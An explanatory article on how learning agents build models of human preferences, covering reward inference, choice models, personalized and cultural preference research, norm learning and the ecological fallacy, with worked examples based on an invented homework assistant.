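# How learning agents model diverse human behaviour, and how they change the people they model

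## What a learning agent's model of a person contains

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and uses data to choose better ones. Driving software, household robots, film recommenders and chat assistants can all be learning agents. An agent that works with people needs a human model, the part of the agent that represents what those people want or what they will do next. A human model can be explicit, such as a formula that scores films for each viewer, or implicit in a neural network trained on human data. Good human models are hard to build because people differ from one another and the agent's own actions can change them.

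In this invented example, a study assistant can give a student a hint, a partial solution or a full solution to each homework problem. There are two types of student, and the assistant cannot see which type a student is. The numbers show how much each kind of help is worth to a student, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Share of students | Hint | Partial solution | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
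| Type A | 60% | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Type B | 40% | 0 | 7 | 10 |

A type is a hidden variable that represents how one person differs from others. Here it is one of two categories.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards by trial and error, researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Liu and Tang, 2023), a survey of methods for training several agents together, defines an MDP as $\langle S, A, R, p, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, each a description of the situation at one moment, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition probabilities $p$ give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on anything earlier. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each outcome.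 The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

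Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the chance outcomes of following the policy.

For the study assistant, the state might be the problem on the screen and the student's attempts so far, the actions are the three kinds of help, and the reward is an entry in the table. However, the assistant is not told which row of the table applies.

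*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this kind of ignorance as a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both act, and the next state depends on both actions. The reward function, $R(s, a_{\text{person}}, a_{\text{robot}}; \theta)$, has a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$, but both receive the same reward, so the robot can do well only by serving wants it does not yet know. The paper proves that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, which is a probability for each value $\theta$ might have.

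The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In the paper's office-supplies example, the person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. A person with $\theta = 0.52$ slightly prefers paperclips, and working alone she would make two, worth 1.04. If the robot starts with every $\theta$ equally likely and assumes she acts as an expert would alone, seeing two paperclips will lead it to conclude that $\theta$ is above 0.5. It will then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. People who know that an agent is learning from them can therefore have good reason to act differently from people who don't, and an agent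 that ignores this will misread them.

In the definition, $\theta$ is static, so the person's wants stay the same for the whole game.

### What a person wants and what a person will do

A human model can hold a reward function, which represents what someone wants, or a policy, which predicts what someone will do. *Modeling Human Behavior* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022), a survey of quantitative models of people, describes a family of learning methods for each. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it has observed. In imitation learning, it fits a policy directly to the behaviour, without estimating a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes more computation, because the agent has to work out a new policy each time it revises its estimate of the reward. But the reward function describes the person's goal, which may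 still hold in a new environment where the old behaviour would make no sense.

If a student asks for the full solution every night at eleven, a policy trained to imitate her will predict her next request very well. It won't show whether a hint would be worth more to her, since a deadline or tiredness may explain the requests. An agent can predict behaviour from a reward function and a rule for how people choose, but inferring what people want from their behaviour always takes extra assumptions.

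*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that agents often do better to learn the causes of behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and private information, than to learn strategies directly. The paper points out that, in principle, an agent that knew enough about another's strategy could cooperate without knowing what the other wants. But nobody can observe a whole strategy, and most games have far too many possible strategies to search through.

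*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car drove in front of a simulated human driver on a three-lane road, with trucks blocking the centre and right lanes ahead. To do well, the robot had to merge into the left lane ahead of the human and get the human to make room. One version of the robot inferred a reward function for the driver, with weights on things like avoiding collisions and making progress. Other versions used a neural network to predict the driver's moves. The reward-based robot needed the least data. The network did not improve with more pre-recorded data, and even fresh data from the robot's own driving did not seem to be enough until the researchers added examples gathered under the best possible robot behaviour.

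The first comparison gave the reward-based robot an advantage because the simulated driver followed exactly the assumptions built into the robot. Swamy and colleagues then broke those assumptions. The robot still did well, but partly by luck. Its predictions were no more accurate than the network's, but their errors happened to work well with short-horizon planning. The robot also transferred better to a new situation. Because the study used one task and no real drivers, these results suggest, but do not establish, that assuming a reward function helps when data are scarce.

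### From choices to rewards

To infer a reward function from choices, an agent needs a formula that links the two. For a choice between two options, the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If the options have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that the person picks $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

For a type A student, a hint has a reward of 10 and a partial solution has a reward of 7. The difference is 3, and $1/(1+e^{-3})$ is about 0.95, so she picks the hint about 95 times in 100. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 110 and 107 would give the same probability.

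*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to train agents for Atari games and simulated robotics without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward function that made the recorded picks as probable as possible, while the agent trained on the rewards that function predicted. They compared these rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. This assumption lowers the student's 95% to about 91% and caps the probability at 95%, however large the difference in reward. Developers of language models later adopted the method. *Reinforcement Learning from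 Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, presents Bradley-Terry as the basis of the standard reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score for each answer.

For more than two options there is the Boltzmann formula, also known as noisy rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ in essentially this form:

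$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With all three kinds of help on offer and $\beta = 0.1$, a type A student picks the hint about 47% of the time, the partial solution 35% and the full solution 17%. At $\beta = 1$, the student picks the hint 95% of the time. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

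Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula once the modeller specifies which options the person was choosing among. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward. The weakness of this approach is that the modeller often has to guess the options. A student who never asks for a hint may not know that the assistant gives hints.

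Under the formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options also does not depend on what else is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that the Boltzmann policy is the only one that satisfies this condition and a few other axioms. Pitis means this as guidance for designing agents, not as a description of how people choose, and adds that the condition fails when options resemble each other. For example, suppose the assistant offers a second hint with the same content in different words, also worth 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that the student takes one of the two hints rises from 47% to 64%, although the second hint offers no new kind of help.

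### One model for everyone, or one for each person

Neither formula specifies whose reward $r$ is. Designers of language models normally use a population-level model, which means they fit one reward function to choices pooled from many people and apply it to everyone. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, points out that the standard training objective drops the index that records which annotator gave each judgement. The shared function can then average opposing tastes into a score that suits neither side.

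In an individual-level model, the predictions depend on data about the particular person. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give a common form of it:

$$r_u(x, y) = \mathbf{w}_u^{\top} \boldsymbol{\phi}(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is a query and $y$ a response. The list $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ contains several reward functions that all users share, each scoring one aspect of the response, such as conciseness or formality. Each user $u$ has their own weights $\mathbf{w}_u$, which sum to one. A user's type is now this list of weights instead of a category. If the two rows of the study assistant's table serve as the shared functions, a pure type A student has weights 1 and 0, while a student with weights 0.8 and 0.2 values the three kinds of help at 8, 7 and 2.

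A model with separate weights for each person still omits a lot. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that human models should be personal, contextual and dynamic. Personal differences include personality and prior knowledge. A conscientious user may judge an agent differently from a careless one, and a novice who cannot demonstrate a task well may still be able to evaluate it, given the right interface. Context includes the setting and its social and cultural norms. A doctor may check a system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Models should be dynamic because the user and the system learn about each other as they interact, and the user's energy and motivation rise and fall. This is a position paper that lists research questions and reports no experiments of its own. Lindner and El-Assady also concede the main counterargument,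 that simple models are popular because they keep learning tractable.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. According to the paper, earlier work on fallible choosers mostly treated the person's policy as fixed. Regret is the gap between the best option's reward and the reward the person actually obtained. The paper proves that an observer who knows only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best, but that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. There is a guarantee for the full reward function if the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, which is the assumption that Lindner and El-Assady distrust.

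### The problem as a 2023 survey stated it

Zhou and colleagues write in their survey that human behaviour varies with geography, culture and belief. In education, agents need to understand students' behaviour well to recommend the right services to each of them. Yet they say research on modelling people is "limited to the societal level", meaning the population level, and ignores the influence that machines may have on human behaviour.

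That is too strong for research on human models as a whole, where work of both kinds already existed, though it may be fair for multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models tuned to single players, which predicted their moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best available models of players at a given skill level.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person whose reward function changes in response to the robot. A person and a robot clear a table together over several rounds. The person does not know that the robot is too weak to lift a bottle full of water. In the model, she acts on partly mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, and each time the robot tries an action, she learns that action's true payoffs with probability $\alpha$.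 The robot can take the best action given her current beliefs, or it can fail on purpose so that she discovers its limits and empties the bottle next time. In an experiment with human participants, teams performed significantly better when the robot used this model than when it used policies that assumed people would adopt its plan completely.

Nikolaidis and colleagues model a person correcting a mistake, whose payoffs move towards a true table that the robot knew from the start. A student who gets full solutions every evening may come to want different help than she did in September, but there is no true table for her to approach. Two later lines of theory, performative prediction and the dynamic-reward decision process, address cases like hers. In the first, using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. The second is an MDP in which the agent's actions can alter the person's reward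 function.

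## How culture and situation shape preferences, and how a model can represent them

Anthropologists and economists have measured how behaviour differs between cultures by having people in many societies play the same games for real money.

### Bargaining in small-scale societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. People in industrial societies offer about 44% on average, and they reject offers below 20% roughly half the time. If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it.

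For *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with one or two days' wages at stake. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one offer, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24% of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half nearly as often as they rejected low ones.

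A model of a selfish player can't explain why anyone would refuse 60% of the money. The researchers think that people facing an unfamiliar game looked for something similar in their own lives. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift makes the receiver subordinate and creates a debt that the giver can call in later. The Orma of Kenya played a different game, in which each player can pay into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out. They quickly named it after *harambee*, the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58% of their stakes.

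Two features of a society's economy explained 68% of the variation in average offers: how much people gain from working with others outside the family, and how much they rely on markets. Sex, age and relative wealth did not predict what individuals offered. The 68% is rough because it is based on fewer than twenty group averages and on the researchers' own rankings of the societies on both features.

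*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) replaced the market ranking with a measurement of the share of calories each household buys. The study covered 2,148 people in 15 populations, five of which had taken part in the first project. Across three games, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher for each 20-percentage-point increase in purchased calories. At that rate, people who buy all their food would offer 10 to 17 points more than people who buy none. The data can't show whether markets make people fairer or fair dealing lets markets grow, but the researchers suspect that each supports the other.

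### Variation between and within countries

Researchers chose the societies in these studies for their contrasts, so the results can't show how much of the world's variation lies between groups. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which can be used to estimate this. It covers nationally representative samples, 80,000 people in total, from 76 countries that together hold about 90% of the world's population. To select the survey questions, the researchers tested many candidates against choices that people made for real money, and kept the ones that predicted those choices best. They then used the survey responses to calculate how much of the variation among individuals comes from differences between country averages.

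| Preference | One of the questions behind it | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | A payment today, or a larger one in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros would you donate? | 12.3% |
| Returning favours | How valuable a present would you give a stranger who helped you? | 12.0% |
| Risk taking | A sure payment, or an even chance of a larger one? | 9.0% |
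| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |
| Taking revenge | Would you punish unfair treatment, even at a cost? | 7.0% |

The rest of the variation, at least 86% for every preference, is among people in the same country, so nationality predicts an individual's preferences only weakly. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each measure rests on one to three questions, and noise makes the countries' share look smaller than it is. Still, with about 1,000 people in a typical national sample, the averages of around 80% of all pairs of countries differ significantly on any given preference.

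Falk and colleagues also found that the relationship between personal characteristics and preferences can vary by country. Women are less willing than men to take risks in almost every country, but the way patience changes with age appears to depend on how developed the country is. A model that simply adds a fixed adjustment for age to a fixed adjustment for nationality will therefore be wrong in some countries.

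In the Moral Machine, an online experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't spare everyone. The experiment collected more than 40 million data points. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, people worldwide shared nine preferences. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern, which differed in how much weight people gave these preferences. People in the Western cluster, for instance, were much more likely to strongly prefer saving the larger number.

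*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) later found the same thing in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was universal, but its strength varied by country. For a human model, this suggests that people in different cultures may share a set of considerations but weight them differently, which is how the reward function of Lee and colleagues treats individuals.

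The Moral Machine is much weaker evidence about individuals. It had 1.3 million respondents and showed each of them 13 scenarios. To build a moral profile of each person, *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* used only the respondents who had answered all 13 and taken part only once, which left 51,122 people, or about 4%.

### What people want from AI

Research on preferences about AI has used smaller samples. For PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and chose between the answers. All of these people were English-speaking crowdworkers, and only 1% of the comparisons were in another language. Participants were also asked in a survey to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI should behave.

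Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted those 1,500 descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted unpopular or politically incorrect facts. An answer that satisfies people who want expert consensus could easily annoy those who want unpopular facts.

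People disagreed on other matters. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be human-like and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. Other things equal, people from Latin America were also about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe about 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these regional differences as hypotheses, because they made no predictions in advance and tested many combinations. Sorting the answers into categories was also subjective, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

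For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, translated into a local language, and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to differ along a known dimension of values. They focused on two dimensions from the long-running World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. In all five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of these values.

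The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers were both secular and self-expressive, compared with only 41% of people's scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may answer differently. The human scores exclude every case in which someone preferred the fourth option, a standard answer from the language model Llama. They therefore show only how people chose among the three prepared answers, and may overstate how unhappy people are with standard ones.

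The same team released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant had 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so researchers can learn more about each person. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can also see how much opinions differ on a single question.

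### The same person in different situations

A person's own choices also vary with the setting. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 people in the United States play a cooking game in which two chefs work side by side and score separately. The chef on the left is close to the onions, while the chef on the right has to walk much further to get them. The chef on the left can help by passing onions across, but this leaves less time to cook. Each participant played on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, for a minute each time. Participants did not know that their partner was always a computer program.

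In the middle round, half the participants had a partner who passed them onions and half had one who never did. When they returned to the left, those who had received help gave away about twice as many onions per soup as they had at first, while the others behaved much as before. Because the researchers assigned partners at random, the help must have caused the change. Although the people and the kitchen were the same as two minutes earlier, a model fitted to the first round would have underestimated how much the helped participants shared.

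The way a situation is described can also affect how people behave in it. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. People also say that their wishes depend on the setting. Some PRISM respondents asked for one behaviour by default and another on request, such as an AI that never sounds human "unless otherwise asked". The question invited them to mention different contexts, so their answers can't show how often people would think of this unprompted.

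### Fixed scores for countries

The simplest way to include culture in a model of human behaviour is to look up a country's scores. The psychologist Geert Hofstede rated countries on several cultural dimensions, including long-term orientation and uncertainty avoidance, and a designer can use these ratings as settings. For example, an assistant might explain risks at greater length in countries with high uncertainty avoidance.

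The questions behind Hofstede's dimensions measure less than the dimensions' names suggest. Falk and colleagues note that long-term orientation is based partly on how proud people are of their citizenship, and uncertainty avoidance partly on how people describe their health. The scores also come mainly from IBM employees. Across 56 countries, long-term orientation correlates at 0.44 with patience in the Global Preference Survey, so the two are related but far from interchangeable. Hofstede's scores make Eastern European and Asian countries look considerably more patient than the survey does. A designer who switched from one source to the other would change how the agent treats hundreds of millions of people, even if their preferences stayed the same.

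Even with better measurement, one score per country would still leave out the differences among that country's people, and it would stay the same whatever a person is doing.

### Context as an input to the reward function

A more flexible approach gives the reward function three inputs:

$$r(\text{outcome}, \text{context}, \text{person})$$

The context describes the situation, which can include the task, the time, the place and who else is present. The output is the value of the outcome to that person in that situation.

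Suppose that a type A student values a hint, a partial solution and a full solution at 10, 7 and 0 on an ordinary evening, but at 2, 7 and 9 in the hour before a deadline. One problem in four comes up in that last hour. The average values are then 8, 7 and 2.25, so an assistant that ignores context always gives a hint, for an average value of 8. An assistant that accounts for the deadline gives hints on ordinary evenings and full solutions in the last hour, which raises the average to 9.75.

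Ignoring context also leads an agent to wrong conclusions about people. Before a deadline, this student chooses a full solution over a hint, as a type B student always would. Suppose the assistant starts out 60% sure that she is type A. It uses the Bradley-Terry model and allows a 10% chance that any choice is random, as Christiano and colleagues did. After this one choice, it will be 93% sure that she is type B, because it attributes the choice to her type rather than to the deadline.

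The cost of adding context is data. If the model of Lee and colleagues has five shared reward functions and there are twenty kinds of situation, a separate list of weights for every situation means 100 numbers per person instead of 5. A designer can economise by assuming that a situation shifts everyone's weights in the same way:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{person, context}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{person}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{context}}$$

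The model then needs only one extra list per situation, $\mathbf{v}$, which it can learn from everyone's data. But it can't represent a student who becomes more determined to work alone when facing a deadline.

Whoever builds the model also has to decide what counts as context. If tiredness matters and nobody records it, the model will attribute its effects to the person. If the description is so detailed that no situation ever recurs, the model can fit every past choice but fail to predict new ones. Choices also depend on the context as the person perceives it. An experimenter would have described the Orma as playing an anonymous game with a common pot, and a model given that description would have missed the village collections that the players had in mind.

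### Learning a group's reward function from its behaviour

An agent can also learn a culture's values by watching people. Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to do this in their cooking game. Of their participants, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

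The researchers cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. They described every moment with 18 numbers, such as the player's distance from the stove and whether the other chef had an onion. A neural network turned those numbers into a reward. To train it, the researchers repeatedly found a policy that did well under the current reward, compared how often it and the human players reached each state of the game, and adjusted the reward to shrink the difference.

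Each group's play yielded a separate reward function. On a scale where having an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. The difference carried over to six new kitchen layouts without further training. The researchers then used the same two numbers in a new task, where an agent with a regular income decides whether to give money to a poorer one. The agent with the number learned from Latino players donated more often.

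That last result follows almost directly from the set-up. The researchers mapped onions to money by hand, and an agent that is rewarded more for the other player's money will tend to give more away. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in it, and Oliveira and colleagues say this needs testing.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is cultural. The White group was 78% female and the Latino group 52%, and gender also affected sharing. The gap between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Each learned function is still a population-level model, fitted to a smaller population.

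### Norms inferred from approval and disapproval

Agents can learn from people's reactions as well as from their actions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when it is encouraged by an established pattern of sanctions shared across a large group of strangers. Some norms are explicit, such as laws and proverbs. Others are implicit and nobody could state them precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

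An agent that infers norms takes in records of what someone did, in what situation, and how others reacted. It produces an estimate of how people would react to an action. In a simple version, with $n_+$ approving and $n_-$ disapproving reactions to action $a$ in context $c$, the estimate is

$$\hat{n}(a, c) = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-}$$

If 18 out of 20 reactions to copying a solution in class are disapproving, the estimate is $(2 - 18)/20 = -0.8$.

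This method works worst for the norms that people follow best. If hardly anyone copies in front of the teacher, there are hardly any reactions to count. The 2010 study by Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues avoided the problem with a game for three players. One player divides money with a second, and a third can pay to fine the first. Before learning how the money was divided, the third player states which divisions they would punish, starting with one that gives the second player 0% and going up in steps of 10%, so the answers cover even divisions that nobody makes. Punishment was more common in larger communities. An agent in ordinary life can't run such an experiment, so when it sees no punishment, it has to guess whether people accept the behaviour or just rarely do it.

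A norm also differs from a want. A student may want the full solution even though her teacher and classmates would all disapprove, and an assistant that has learned only the norm cannot represent this conflict. Leibo and colleagues add that norms are often arbitrary, change over time, and can sustain bad behaviour as well as good.

### Preferences as products of social influence

Most of these methods take preferences as given. They assume that a person has a reward function, which may vary with the situation, and that the agent's job is to find it. Leibo and colleagues instead propose that people decide by pattern completion, much as a language model continues a text. The brain takes in the situation and what has happened so far, and produces a likely next step. Someone may lower her voice at a funeral without weighing any rewards, because she has seen how people behave at funerals and how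 others react to those who behave differently. On this view, her preferences are products of social influence and can change as the people around her change.

Henrich and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2001, writing that preferences are "shaped by the economic and social interactions of everyday life". They warned that forecasts of a new policy's effects may fail if they assume preferences stay the same.

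The two views lead to different designs. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone. A designer who thinks in terms of rewards has to specify what each object is worth to its owner, or get the robot to infer it. Leibo and colleagues point out that a robot built on a language model can be told to behave as a human janitor would, because its training data already contain the pattern. They expect such systems to fail differently, by losing track of their role. They also doubt that a society has any shared goal for an agent to discover. They think people who want incompatible things live together because they have ways to settle conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate.

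The evidence on context fits this account well. Presenting a game as gift-giving changes how people play, which wouldn't happen if they chose by payoffs alone. However, a reward function that takes context as an input can fit the same behaviour, so the evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Leibo and colleagues don't insist that brains really work as their account describes, and say a theory can be judged only by its usefulness.

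The Global Preference Survey provides some evidence for the older view. People who chose larger, later payments in its hypothetical questions were more likely to save and had more education, and such links between preferences and behaviour looked similar in almost every country. Something about these people carries over from one situation to another. Preferences may therefore come from social influence and still be stable enough for an agent to learn. How stable they are has to be measured, and probably differs between patience with money and taste in homework help.

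### Steering language models towards different values

Instead of representing culture explicitly, a developer might try to steer a language model towards the values of whoever is using it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether common training methods can do this. They took prompts from PRISM and chose a target, such as traditional values. For each prompt, a judge (another language model) picked the candidate answer closest to the target. They trained versions of Llama on these picks, and the judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original.

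Training barely worked when the candidates were ordinary answers, even when they came from 21 different models. The trained models beat the originals about half the time, as they would by chance. The success rate rose to between 70% and 90% when the candidates were four answers that a single model wrote together, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values".

Steering language models towards traditional values failed at first because people had too few traditional answers to choose from. If someone who has lost a relative would like an answer that mentions faith, but all four candidates are secular, their choice can't reveal that preference. Only 15% of ordinary sets of four contained at least one traditional answer. Instructing the models to vary the values in their answers raised this to 60%, so they could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default.

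The language of the question also changes the result. The models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less than in English. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. Testing only in English would have misrepresented the answers Hindi speakers get.

The success rates come from the same judge model that chose the training answers. They show that a training method can pick up a consistent value from suitable data, but not that anyone in Brazil or India would prefer the trained model. The targets were also the ends of two scales of values, and people in every country surveyed were spread across both. A model steered to the average Brazilian position would still give many Brazilians answers they don't want.

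## What is lost when a model is fitted to population data

Designers fit human models to pooled data because they rarely have much data about any one person. But an agent that relies on accurate population statistics can still be wrong about the individual it is helping, and more pooled data won't fix this.

### Relations between groups and relations between people

In the United States census of 1930, regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. It would be natural to conclude that immigrants were more likely to be able to read than people born in the country. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed that the opposite was true. These are the counts for people aged ten and over, in thousands:

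| | Foreign-born | Native-born |
|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,304 | 2,614 |
| Literate | 11,913 | 81,441 |
| Share illiterate | 9.9% | 3.1% |

The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 among individuals, on a scale from −1 to 1. But it was −0.526 when calculated from percentages for states, and −0.619 when calculated from percentages for nine larger regions. Inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

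Two invented regions show how a correlation across regions can have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. In the first, 20% of people are immigrants, and 8% of immigrants and 1% of natives are illiterate, so the overall illiteracy rate is 2.4%. In the second, only 2% are immigrants, and 8% of immigrants and 6% of natives are illiterate, so the overall rate is about 6%. Immigrants are more likely than natives to be illiterate in both regions, yet the region with more immigrants has less illiteracy.

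Robinson also gave an equation that links the correlations. Rearranged, it is

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_{\text{groups}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)} \; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among all individuals, $r_{\text{groups}}$ the correlation among group averages, and $r_{\text{within}}$ the average correlation inside the groups. The square of $\eta_X$ is the share of the variation in $X$ that lies between groups. In the Global Preference Survey that share was 13.5% for patience and 9.0% for risk taking, so $\eta_X \eta_Y$ is about 0.11. Even if the two preferences correlated perfectly across country averages, that would add only 0.11 to the correlation among individuals, which therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation within countries.

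It is still easy to assume that a correlation across nations also holds among individuals. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers that compared nations, discusses a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations. Among individuals, meta-analyses find that religious people tend to be more satisfied. An assistant that knew only the national figures would wrongly expect religious users to be less satisfied with their lives than other users.

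### Differences between people and changes within one person

Data about individuals can also mislead if each person appears only once. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. A typing tutor that told a student to speed up to make fewer mistakes would be wrongly applying a pattern found across typists to a single typist.

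Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) used this example in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* to introduce a test of how well group results describe individuals. They took six existing datasets with many measurements of the same people's moods or heart activity. In one, 78 people, more than half of them with an anxiety disorder or depression, answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Fisher and colleagues calculated each person's correlations over time, then assembled 78 snapshots, each containing one report from every person, and calculated the same correlations across people.

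Depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people, but at only 0.47 on average within a person over time. For fear and avoidance of activities, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.23, and individuals differed a great deal. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that a few people even had a negative correlation, so they seemed more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

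Fisher and colleagues compared nine correlations across all six datasets. The average within-person correlation roughly matched the group correlation in four cases and differed in five. In all nine, the correlation varied two to four times as much across individuals as across the snapshots.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the spread among snapshots measures how much the result changed from one moment to the next in the same set of people. It can be small even if those people differ widely from one another. The spread among individuals is better evidence. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, it was 0.22 even after the researchers removed the carry-over from one report to the next. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.07, so most of the differences between people are real.

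Group averages can also hide individual differences outside questionnaires. Mood disorders are associated with higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* describes a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the link between mood and cortisol over time varied widely from person to person.

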